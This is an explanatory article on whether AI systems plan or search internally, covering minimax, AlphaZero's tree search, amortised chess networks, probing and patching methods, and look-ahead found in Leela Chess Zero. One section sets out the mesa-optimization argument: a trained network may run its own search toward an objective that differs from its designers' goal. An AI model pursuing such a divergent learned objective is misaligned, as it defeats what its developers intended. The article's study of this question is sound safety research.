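# Planning and Search Inside AI Systems, and What They Mean for Predictability

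## What does it mean for an AI to plan or search?

An AI system plans when it chooses an action because of what that action leads to later. The oldest way to do this is search. The system generates several candidate actions or plans, scores them, and uses the scores to choose one. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon proposed chess programs that searched this way in the early 1950s. IBM's Deep Blue used search to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo combined it with neural networks to beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Programmers wrote the search in all of these systems, so anyone with the code could find it there.

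The language models behind today's chatbots contain no hand-written search code. They are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of numbers set by training. Training may still produce a search procedure in them, as some theorists expect, or they may rely on a very large stock of learned reactions to patterns. The difference matters for predicting them, since a system that searches can choose an action it has never taken before because that action scored best.

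### The parts of a search

A search needs candidate actions to compare, a world model that represents how actions change the situation, an evaluation function that scores actions or outcomes, and a choice rule, which is usually to take the highest score.

Suppose a delivery robot has enough battery for two more trips. The first can go east or west, and that choice determines which second trips are possible.

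| First trip | Points now | Second trip | Points then | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 5 | Bakery | 1 | 6 |
| East | 5 | Library | 0 | 5 |
| West | 2 | Hospital | 9 | 11 |
| West | 2 | School | 3 | 5 |

A rule that takes the best immediate score sends the robot east, where it can earn at most 6 points. A search over all four plans sends it west, where it can earn 11. The search picks the first action a with the highest r(a) + max r(a, b), where r(a) is the score now and r(a, b) is the score of a second action b taken after a. That total is 5 + 1 for east and 2 + 9 for west. An error in any of the parts the search relies on can lead to a worse choice. If the world model is out of date and omits that another robot has already served the hospital, the search still sends the robot west, where it earns 5 points instead of the 6 it could have earned by going east.

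In a two-player game, an opponent chooses the second action, so the maximum over second actions becomes a minimum. This procedure is called minimax. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives a small tree with three moves and three replies to each. Depending on the reply, the player gets 6, 1 or 2 after the first move, 3, 4 or 2 after the second, and 1, 6 or 5 after the third. A good opponent holds the player to 1, 2 and 1 respectively, so the second move is best, even though both of the others could lead to a 6.

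Look-ahead is a looser term than search. It means representing future steps and using them to choose the present one, whether or not the system compares several options. A hiker who pictures one route to the summit and takes its first turning is looking ahead, and if she pictures three routes and takes the shortest, she is also searching.

### Choosing without working out consequences

A heuristic maps a situation to an action or a score without working out what follows. Examples include choosing the action with the higher immediate score and counting the pieces on each side of a chessboard. Heuristics and search are usually used together. Plaat explains that chess programs search because a piece count doesn't account for a capture that is about to change it. The programs cannot search to the end of the game, so they stop partway and use a heuristic to score the positions they have reached.

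An amortised policy is a network that outputs good choices immediately because training has already done the work of finding them. The term comes from statistics, and *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, brought it into discussions of how AI systems choose. The post distinguishes direct optimisation, which computes an answer afresh for each new situation, from amortised optimisation, which learns a map from situations to answers. Learning the map takes a lot of computation, but using it takes little.

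Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, to score every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. This took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on a single thread. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict the scores. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, without any program looking at later positions during play. In a tournament among engines, it rated 2299, below the 2711 of the Stockfish that had labelled its data. On that scale, a 400-point lead means scoring about ten of every eleven points.

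The boundary isn't sharp. A short program runs this network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest score, which technically meets the definition of a one-step search. But the program doesn't explicitly work out the consequences of each move, and we can't tell from playing strength alone whether the network does something like this internally.

A network trained on thousands of delivery maps labelled with the right answers might likewise output "west" for the robot at once, and an observer who saw only the choice could not tell whether the network had searched. The two methods would behave differently on maps unlike any in training. Conjecture argues in its post that the amortised network then depends entirely on how well it generalises, while a search with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. Conjecture expects advanced systems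 to mix the two.

### Why every search must prune

A chess position has about 35 legal moves. Counting each player's turn as one move, there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 lines of play two moves ahead, and 35 to the power k lines k moves ahead. Four moves give 1.5 million lines, six give 1.8 billion, and ten give about 2.8 million billion. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that Stockfish at the time examined 70 million positions a second. At that speed, checking the end of every six-move line would take 26 seconds, and checking the end of every ten-move line would take more than a year.

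So every practical search leaves most of the tree unexamined. A method called alpha-beta pruning can skip part of the tree without ever changing the final choice. In Plaat's small tree, a program examines the first two moves and finds that the second guarantees 2. The first reply it checks to the third move leaves only 1, which already makes the third move worse than the second, so the program can skip the other two replies. At best, pruning reduces the number of end positions examined to roughly its square root, from a million to about a thousand in Plaat's example, which lets a program search twice as deep with the same effort.

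Alpha-beta pruning reaches that best case only if it examines the strongest moves first. Even then, the number of positions it examines is roughly the square root of the total, which still grows exponentially with depth. Programs therefore also stop at some depth and rely on the evaluation function, or skip moves that look poor. These shortcuts can miss the best move, since a strong attack sometimes begins with a move that looks weak.

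### AlphaZero: a learned network inside a written search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is the clearest case of a search that programmers wrote around a network that learned. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move, a first guess at what deserves attention, together with a value between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The rules of the game serve as the world model, and the programmers supplied them. The search itself is Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of positions one simulated line at a time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the steps for AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor:

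1. Selection. From the current position the program walks down the tree, at each point taking the move a with the highest Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average value found behind the move so far, P(a) is the network's probability for it, N(a) is how often earlier simulations took it, N is the total for all moves at that point, and c is a constant that sets the weight on exploring.
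2. Expansion. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it.
3. Evaluation. One run of the network gives the new position a value and gives its moves their probabilities.
4. Backup. The program carries the value back along the path and updates the averages and the counts.

The formula favors moves with high average results but also moves that have had few visits. For example, suppose c = 1 and there have been 16 visits so far. Move A, with 15 visits, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.6, scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.65. Move B, with one visit, an average of 0.40 and a probability of 0.3, scores 0.40 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 1.00. The next simulation goes to B despite its lower average. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the averages matter more. In competition, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

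AlphaZero's network reduces the search in two ways. The program rarely visits moves with low probability, and it uses the network's value estimate instead of playing each line to the end. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's speed, yet lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

During training, the search also improves the network. AlphaZero plays itself, using 800 simulations a move, and the training process adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts and its values closer to the actual results. The network learns to approximate the search's results without running it, so the next search starts from better guesses. But the network doesn't capture all the benefit of searching. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero was rated 1777 using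 only its move probabilities, 1992 using only its value estimates, and 2470 as the full program with 400 simulations.

MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), runs the same kind of search using a world model it has learned instead of rules supplied by programmers. Extra search helped much less in Atari video games than in Go, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari.

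### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or punctuation marks. It outputs a probability for every possible next token. A simple program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so even a long essay comes out one token at a time.

Each of those runs is a forward pass. The input goes through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the one below. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. Conjecture saw this as an obstacle to powerful search within a single pass, because tree search needs repetition and branching, but said that scale or new designs might remove the obstacle.

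Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network's layers compute. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is small by current standards, but it produces about 1.3 million activations in one pass, counting only the main output of each layer (79 input tokens × 16 layers × 1,024 numbers per token). Researchers can record every activation, but none is labeled with what it represents. Any planning that takes place in the activations without appearing in the output is latent planning.

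A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input to every later pass, so the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. This lets it carry out more steps in sequence than the fixed depth of a single pass allows. People can also read the chain of thought, though it may not accurately reflect the process behind the answer.

### Where a search can sit

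A search may run in a program outside the neural network, in the network's hidden activations or in written text. AlphaZero's search runs in an outside program, and engineers have built similar programs around language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which a position is a partly finished chain of reasoning, a move is the next sentence or paragraph, and a position's value is the estimated chance of reaching a correct answer from there.

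Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, built two of the three kinds from one model. They trained it on game records in text form to track the board, list legal moves and score them. In one set-up, a tree search program used the model as its world model and evaluation function, and reached grandmaster strength at chess while considering only about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. In the other, the model wrote out a search tree, up to three moves deep, before naming its choice. In one of their examples, as with the robot, the model's immediate scores favour one move, but the written search finds a different one, which is the only move that wins. They call this second method "internal search", which can be confusing because the tree is written out where anyone can read it.

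Search in activations is the hard case because people didn't write it and can't read it directly. It could also exist alongside the other kinds. For example, the network inside a chess engine may itself look ahead while the surrounding program searches. Researchers have tested this possibility on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero.

### What probes and causal interventions can establish

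A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some fact from another model's activations. To test whether the robot's network represents the hospital before the first trip, they would record its activations on many maps, note the second stop each time, and train the probe to predict that stop from the activations. Success on new maps would show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes this gap as a main limitation of the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still urges caution about what the presence of information can prove.

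A probe that predicts a model's future tokens doesn't necessarily show that the model is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The sequence is easy to predict, and producing it doesn't require planning.

In a causal intervention, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) applies one common form, activation patching, to Leela. The researchers run the network on two chess positions that differ in one detail, such as an added piece. Then they run it on the first position again, replacing one activation with its counterpart from the second. If the preferred move changes, that activation carried information the network was using.

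Probes and interventions can disagree. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in one half of a model called BAGEL, a probe read spatial information well, but interventions at the same place had no selective effect on spatial answers. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews two problems with interventions. They can leave part of the target information intact, or damage other information that correlates with it. So an intervention with no effect is weak evidence that a network does not plan, and a large effect is stronger evidence that it does if comparable changes elsewhere have little effect.

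### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say a network "plans" may mean that it represents a future step, that it uses this representation to choose what to do now, or that it compares several possible futures.

An accurate probe supports the claim that a network represents a future step. If a probe can decode "hospital" from the robot's network before the first trip, the network represents that step, but the representation might be a by-product of having already selected west.

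To show that a network looks ahead, we must change its representation of a future outcome and check whether its present behavior changes. Overwriting "hospital" with "bakery", for example, should turn the robot east. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes this causal requirement in its definition of planning in text: a representation of a later token must be active early and must influence the tokens that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning from sites that drive the output.

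The robot's network need not search. It might work out only the western route and take it whenever that route looks good enough. To show that the network compares routes, researchers would have to find both routes in the activations, along with something that acts as a score for each, and then show that raising the eastern score above the western one reverses the choice. Studies seldom go that far. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) at least examines separately how much of a model's computation concerns later tokens and whether the model keeps alternative correct continuations available. Jenner and colleagues state that their evidence concerns look-ahead along a single line of play, and that they did not test whether the network compares different lines.

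## Does training push capable systems towards internal search?

Few studies test whether trained networks compare several futures, and much of the case for expecting this is therefore theoretical. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the argument that framed the debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents.

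Behaviour alone cannot satisfy this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the search was done by its designer, not by the cap. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, is an optimizer because it searches for good weights, adjusting them a little at a time to reduce errors. The resulting network usually isn't an optimizer. An image classifier, for example, can be very accurate without comparing any options. If training produces a network that runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and the training procedure the base optimizer.

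A mesa-optimizer's evaluation function is whatever happened to work in training, and it may differ from the objective the programmers used. Suppose an agent is trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Searching for red things would earn the same score there as searching for doors, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it would lead the agent to the furniture.

### Search adapts to new situations

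Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce search in tasks with so many different situations that a system cannot learn a good response to each one in advance. In tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so learning to search would not improve a system's performance.

They measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit halves the options that remain. Narrowing 1,024 options to one takes 10 bits. This work can happen during training or while the finished network runs. Suppose training supplies P bits in all, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a search that does x bits of work in every situation uses up f(x) of the training bits. Training spreads the remainder over the N situations, so each one receives

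(P − f(x)) / N + x bits.

As an illustration, suppose training supplies P = 1,000 bits in total, and a search that does x = 20 bits of work takes f(x) = 200 bits to build. If there are N = 5 kinds of situation, each gets 200 bits without the search and 160 + 20 = 180 with it. If there are 100 kinds, each gets only 10 bits without the search and 8 + 20 = 28 with it. Building the search increases the bits for each kind of situation once N exceeds f(x)/x, which is 10 here.

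Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Chess has a vast number of positions, but checking whether the queen is under attack helps in many of them. When one heuristic helps in many positions, N is effectively much smaller than the number of positions, and heuristics can perform better than the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that most networks of their time were probably collections of finely tuned heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train networks than to run them.

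### A short search can replace a long list of rules

The compression argument relies on training's tendency to favour simple solutions. A program that finds a path through any maze can be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general path-finder even when the training data contain only one maze. Similarly, tree search guided by heuristics is a compact strategy that works in chess, Go and shogi, despite their vast numbers of positions.

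Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, objects that a short program can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is useless in practice. Human programmers often accept slow programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, however, must work within fixed limits on computation and memory, which Vendrov illustrates with 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation used to examine poor candidates can't also be used to improve the network's direct response.

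It is also unclear whether gradient descent favours short descriptions. A commenter on Vendrov's post argued that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training that starts from a random point is more likely to arrive at one. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions with a low norm, a mathematical measure of size, which is different from having a short description. For instance, a large grid of random numbers generally has no description shorter than the grid itself.

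The human brain is the usual example of a search system that an outer selection process produced, but both sides agree that evolution differs from gradient descent. Evolution had to specify the brain indirectly through DNA, which favours compact designs. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore lacks this pressure towards compactness.

### Search takes time and has to be learnable in small steps

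Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of the efficiency objection. They hypothesised that penalising long descriptions would favour mesa-optimizers and that penalising running time would work against them, because a system runs faster if the work has been done in advance. In ordinary language model training, the pressure to be efficient comes from the limit on what the network's layers can do in a forward pass. Training doesn't reward the network for finishing early, because every pass uses the same layers.

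NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that layers don't share weights in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. To run a search that applies an evaluation function five times in sequence during one forward pass, a transformer would need to learn that function five times, in different layers. This removes some of the saving that the compression argument relies on. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, adds that a network with room for only one step of tree search per layer would probably do better with heuristics.

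Gradient descent also has to reach the search through a series of small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm may need to be in place before it improves performance. For example, a world model might not help a chess network choose a move if nothing scores the outcomes it predicts. But the parts could be useful separately. A network that predicts the opponent's reply can use that prediction in a heuristic long before it compares several replies. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be easier to reach in larger networks and in networks that can store intermediate results and return to them.

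Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving randomly generated mazes. No shortcut works well on these tasks, so search is relatively efficient, and a bias towards simplicity could lead training to produce it. Vendrov's argument also allows for networks that pursue goals without comparing options, much as a thermostat turns the heating on or off by comparing the current temperature with the desired one.

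### Searching through constraints and subproblems

The search Vendrov has in mind evaluates candidates and returns the best. But people seldom plan by listing complete plans. NicholasKees and janus give the example of someone planning a long trip, who knows that almost any successful plan includes booking a flight and getting to the airport. These constraints rule out most plans without examining them and divide the problem into smaller ones. In chess, a player who sees a threat to her queen looks first at moves that deal with it. If only 4 of her 35 legal moves do, she has eliminated 31 candidates without evaluating them, which is about three bits of work by Hubinger and colleagues' measure.

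A good internal representation can reduce the amount of search further. Chess masters remember positions from real games well because they group several pieces into one familiar unit, and they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A network that searched over such units would have far fewer options to consider than one that searched over individual pieces.

This weakens the objection that search takes too much computation, since the search no longer has to work through an enormous list. It also gives another reason to expect training to produce a general procedure. A search that breaks problems into subproblems has to solve many different subproblems, even if the system only ever has one final goal, and a procedure that accepts any target can handle all of them. According to an update to Vendrov's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave a similar reply, pointing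 to the recursive structure of search and to heuristics that help with many different goals.

The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. In the discussion under the post, a critic defines it as a process that takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Vendrov replies that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a set of linear equations without trying candidate solutions. Vendrov estimates that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities when they solve a problem, and calls this "not very search-like".

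The broad definition of search makes it easier to argue that training will produce search, but knowing that a system searches in this sense tells us less about how it chooses. If search means generating several candidates and choosing among them by score, then a planner that uses constraints still searches whenever more than one option satisfies the constraints and it compares those options. Vendrov's objection is strong against a network that lists thousands of complete plans, but much weaker against one that compares four ways to save a queen in chess.

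*Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes an intermediate position, using the example of a grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for a systematic tree search, but years of such searches have shaped the heuristics that produce the move. The post predicts that networks will contain a messy mixture of heuristics and fragments of search, with the search-like part growing gradually as models improve. Leela Chess Zero provides some evidence of such a mixture. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found puzzles where the network's middle layers had the right move and look-ahead worked normally, but later layers replaced that move with a safer one.

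### Strong chess without an outside search

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a network that played chess well without a search program around it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues' network is a good test case. They trained it to predict Stockfish's scores, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans.

Stockfish had 50 milliseconds to assess each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion scores for training. The network learned to predict which of 128 bands each move's chance of winning fell into. Ruoss and colleagues tested it on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the network found the whole sequence of moves. It solved 95.4%, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network could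 not have solved this many by memorising positions.

The rating needs some qualification. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this type because the ratings come from fast online games or matches between engines, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. The network also had help from Stockfish in won positions. It scores each position without remembering its earlier moves, so it could switch between ways of winning without completing any. When its five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%, the program around it checked with Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played Stockfish's choice.

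The puzzle results, like the rating, don't show how the network arrives at its scores. Training only compared those scores with Stockfish's, so it would have rewarded pattern recognition and internal look-ahead equally if they gave the same scores.

Ruoss and colleagues found that adding layers can improve a network's performance. Among small networks with the same number of parameters, one with 4 layers solved 40.5% of puzzles, one with 8 solved 79.5%, and one with 16 solved 81.3%. The researchers suggest that a deeper network might be able to carry out more steps of a search. But extra layers also help a network build complicated patterns out of simple ones, and the improvement stopped at 16 layers, with a 32-layer network solving 79.5%.

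Unfamiliar boards should be a better test, since adapting to them is the main advantage of search according to the generalisation argument. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar network after removing unusual positions from its data, such as those with three white queens. On puzzles containing these positions, its first move matched Stockfish's top choice 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. On artificial boards with up to 4 white rooks and 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but 2.0% matched Stockfish's top choice. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start, it played worse than engines with explicit search.

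Heuristics could be expected to produce the failures when applied outside the range of their training, but a network that searched internally would also need a learned evaluation function, which could fail on a board with 15 knights too. The good puzzle results are just as ambiguous, because a heuristic for spotting forks or checkmates may still work when there is an extra queen. Puzzles are also an incomplete measure of chess ability. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, its tactical accuracy rose more than in any of their other experiments, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 rating points.

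So the chess results don't tell us whether Hubinger and colleagues were right about what happens inside such a network.

### Capable agents must encode a world model

Theoretical support is firmer for one part of search, the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, however it was built or trained.

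The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the probabilities of moving between states never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to n subgoals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the permitted failure rate.

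The proof recovers the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a delivery robot gets across a certain bridge with probability 0.7, and researchers who don't know this number want to learn it from the robot. They give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left now and later get across on at most k of 10 attempts, or turn right now and get across on more than k. When k is 6, turning right is best, because the chance of more than 6 successes is 65%. When k is 7, turning left is best, because the chance of at most 7 successes is 62%. From the value of k at which the robot changes its choice, the researchers can tell that the probability is close to 0.7 without looking at the robot's activations.

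A less competent robot may switch at a slightly wrong point, and the theorem limits the resulting error. If p is the true probability, the estimate differs from it by no more than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 101 and at most 0.01 when n = 10,001. So an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent must still encode an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences of subgoals. The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not reveal anything about these probabilities through its choices.

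Real agents will rarely meet the competence condition for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals, in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The model recovered from these agents still became more accurate, on average, as they learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half. The paper also shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

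A world model is still only one part of a search. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. Researchers could recover the bridge's probability from its entries, but looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison of options. The theorem therefore counts against the idea that a very general agent could do without knowledge of how its environment works, but it is compatible with an amortised policy that acquired this knowledge in training and never simulates a future when it acts.

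### Predictions that experiments could check

The toy formula implies that search should become more common as training situations become more varied. To test this, researchers could train identical networks on one maze, a hundred mazes and a million mazes, and check whether each network compares routes internally. Varied mazes in which a shortcut usually works, such as heading towards the corner where most exits lie, would do more to settle the dispute than random mazes, where Vendrov expects that search might appear too. If Vendrov is right, the network should use its limited computation for the shortcut, even if it then fails in the mazes where the shortcut doesn't work.

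*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that trained networks will solve the knapsack problem with heuristics instead of rediscovering the standard dynamic-programming solution. The problem asks for the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit, and the standard solution repeats one simple step to work out the best value for every smaller limit and build up from there. One commenter expected networks with enough layers to rediscover this method, and someone replying on the post's side conceded that such a finding would change their view considerably. The post also predicts that a language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, although the same tree search could play both. A network with a general search procedure should use at least some of the same circuits for both games.

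A general search procedure should also work with a new target. NicholasKees and janus suggest looking for a part of the network that represents the goal separately from the machinery that works out how to reach it. If researchers changed that part in the delivery robot's network from "hospital" to an unfamiliar address, a general search should produce a sensible route there. A collection of learned reactions would probably have no single part that researchers could change to redirect the robot.

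Failing to find complete candidate plans would be weaker evidence against search. NicholasKees and janus note that a network might search over threats or subgoals, which a probe for whole plans would miss. Tests can also look for other signs of planning. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes a checklist for agents that solve box-pushing puzzles. The checklist covers whether a plan improves over successive steps of internal computation, whether the agent revises a blocked or inferior route, and whether it extends several partial plans in parallel. Revising an inferior route is especially relevant because it requires some comparison between alternatives. The most concrete learned planner to examine for these signs is a recurrent network trained on the box-pushing game Sokoban. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how that network works.

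## Do game-playing networks look ahead without a search program?

The most detailed evidence comes from the chess network of Leela Chess Zero, which researchers have studied without its search program, and from a small network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and never had one. Both look ahead, at least in difficult positions. Researchers have also worked out much of the procedure the Sokoban network uses to build a plan and settle on one route.

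### Leela with its search removed

Leela normally plays as AlphaZero does, with a tree search that uses a network. Jenner and colleagues kept only the part of the network that assigns a probability to each move, and ran it for one forward pass per position. Without the search, it still rates above 2600 in online games. It learned by imitating the results of searches that an earlier version of Leela had run. It could have learned to look ahead itself, or become an amortised policy that picks moves without working out their consequences.

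The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so each square has its own activations at every layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store information about a future move at that move's target square, where the piece will land.

They started with 900,000 puzzles from the Lichess website, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. They dropped puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple heuristics might be enough to solve them. They also dropped puzzles that the full network got wrong, because they had no reason to expect its activations to contain the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

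In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

The researchers tested this with activation patching, replacing Leela's activations one square and one layer at a time with those from a slightly altered position. They chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but barely changed the weaker network's, so that the test would isolate what Leela was doing beyond simple heuristics.

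At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability. A fall of 1.88 would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's target square also had large effects, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

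### How a later move affects the first one

Information at h4 can change the knight move only if it reaches g6. In a transformer, components called attention heads copy information between positions. Each layer of Leela has 24 heads, and each head uses 4,096 weights (64 × 64) to set how much information every square receives from every other.

One head in layer 12, labelled L12H12, often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the single weight for that link to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

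Other heads help work out the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 22 heads that link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a knight move, they blocked the knight heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, and they did the same for the other pieces. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for the wrong piece had little effect. These heads occur throughout the 15 layers, which fits the earlier point that a transformer has to learn a repeated step separately in each layer.

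Finally, a probe given the first move's target square predicted the third move's target square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15% accurate on a network with random weights.

The evidence establishes that Leela represents a future move and uses it in these puzzles. But the puzzles are unusual. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't know the exact algorithm or how much look-ahead matters in ordinary positions, and they note that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do. They did not test whether the network compares lines of play. They suggest that the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which has a similar design and strength, may also have learned to look ahead.

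### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's own third and fourth. The fifth move's target square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. It mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else. The seventh move seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe could identify its target square only slightly better than in a random network.

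L12H12 also appears to carry information back from the fifth move. Cruz found that the head responds to a certain pattern of captures whether the pattern comes early or late in the line, which suggests that the network reuses a mechanism. But L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head is more active in other lines. A general look-ahead procedure wouldn't obviously need to divide the work between heads this way, and Cruz says the results can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

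Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to play the other line's first move.

Some of this effect is arithmetic, because the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so lowering B's probability must help its rivals. B's weakening is more informative, because it happened when Cruz disturbed a square that B reaches only on its third move. So the choice between two first moves seems to depend partly on what follows each of them. This is the best evidence that Leela compares futures, but it is only suggestive. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one winning line, the two moves were already nearly tied, and nobody has yet found a separate score for each line in the activations.

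### Right answers that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues use the name "forgotten puzzles" for the puzzles mentioned earlier, in which later layers replace Leela's winning move with a safer one. They found these puzzles with the logit lens, a method that shows which move the network would choose if its remaining layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and checked that the network could finish each one correctly after the right first move was played.

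Look-ahead worked in these puzzles much as it did in the solved ones. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single link in L12H12 still made the right move less likely. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ranked first after the last attention step, so it lost that rank in the last stage of the final layer.

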